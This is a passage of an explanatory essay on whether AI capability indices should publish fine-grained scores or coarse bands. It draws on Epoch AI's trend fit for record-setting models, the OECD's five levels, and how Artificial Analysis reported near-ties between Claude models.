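Eleven tasks from one organisation are too few and too unrepresentative to refute the index. But they do show that an employer can't tell from a record score of 174 whether a model will do a particular job acceptably. That requires a test with a standard for acceptable work, even if the result is only a yes or no.

### The case for fine scores

Defenders of fine scores argue that they are mainly for tracking progress over time, where small errors matter less. Epoch AI points out that individual benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so a combined scale is one of the few ways to compare models from different years. In Epoch's fit to 13 record-setting reasoning models, scores rise 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. An error of 2 points in one model's score hardly affects a trend that covers 26 points.

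A coarse scale could have missed most of that progress. If Epoch had published only 20-point bands, with boundaries at 140 and 160, OpenAI's o1 (142.7 in December 2024) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6 in March 2026) would have shared a band. Their 90% intervals are 12 points apart, so the bands would have hidden fifteen months of clear improvement. The OECD's five levels have the same problem, since a model can improve a great deal without gaining a level.

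Some of the caution that applies to rankings also applies to trends. Epoch's September fit predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in early November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper end of that interval. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had both risen after they were first published, so part of the 6 points above the prediction may come from changes in the index. Comparing the new model with a trend recalculated from the same data would show how much.

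The other main argument is that readers can round a fine score but can't recover detail a publisher has removed. Someone who considers 3 points meaningless can treat 166 and 169 as a tie, while an analyst averaging over many models can still use the difference. The tests on forecasters support this, because rounding to two or three levels discarded real information.

Many readers will look only at the ranking. Publishers can help readers round scores by saying which gaps are too small to matter. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, did this when Claude Fable 5.1 set the highest score on its two tests of office work. The company noted that the lead over Claude Opus 5 was within the confidence interval on one test, and it called the models effectively tied on the other, where the scores were 1,694 and 1,685.
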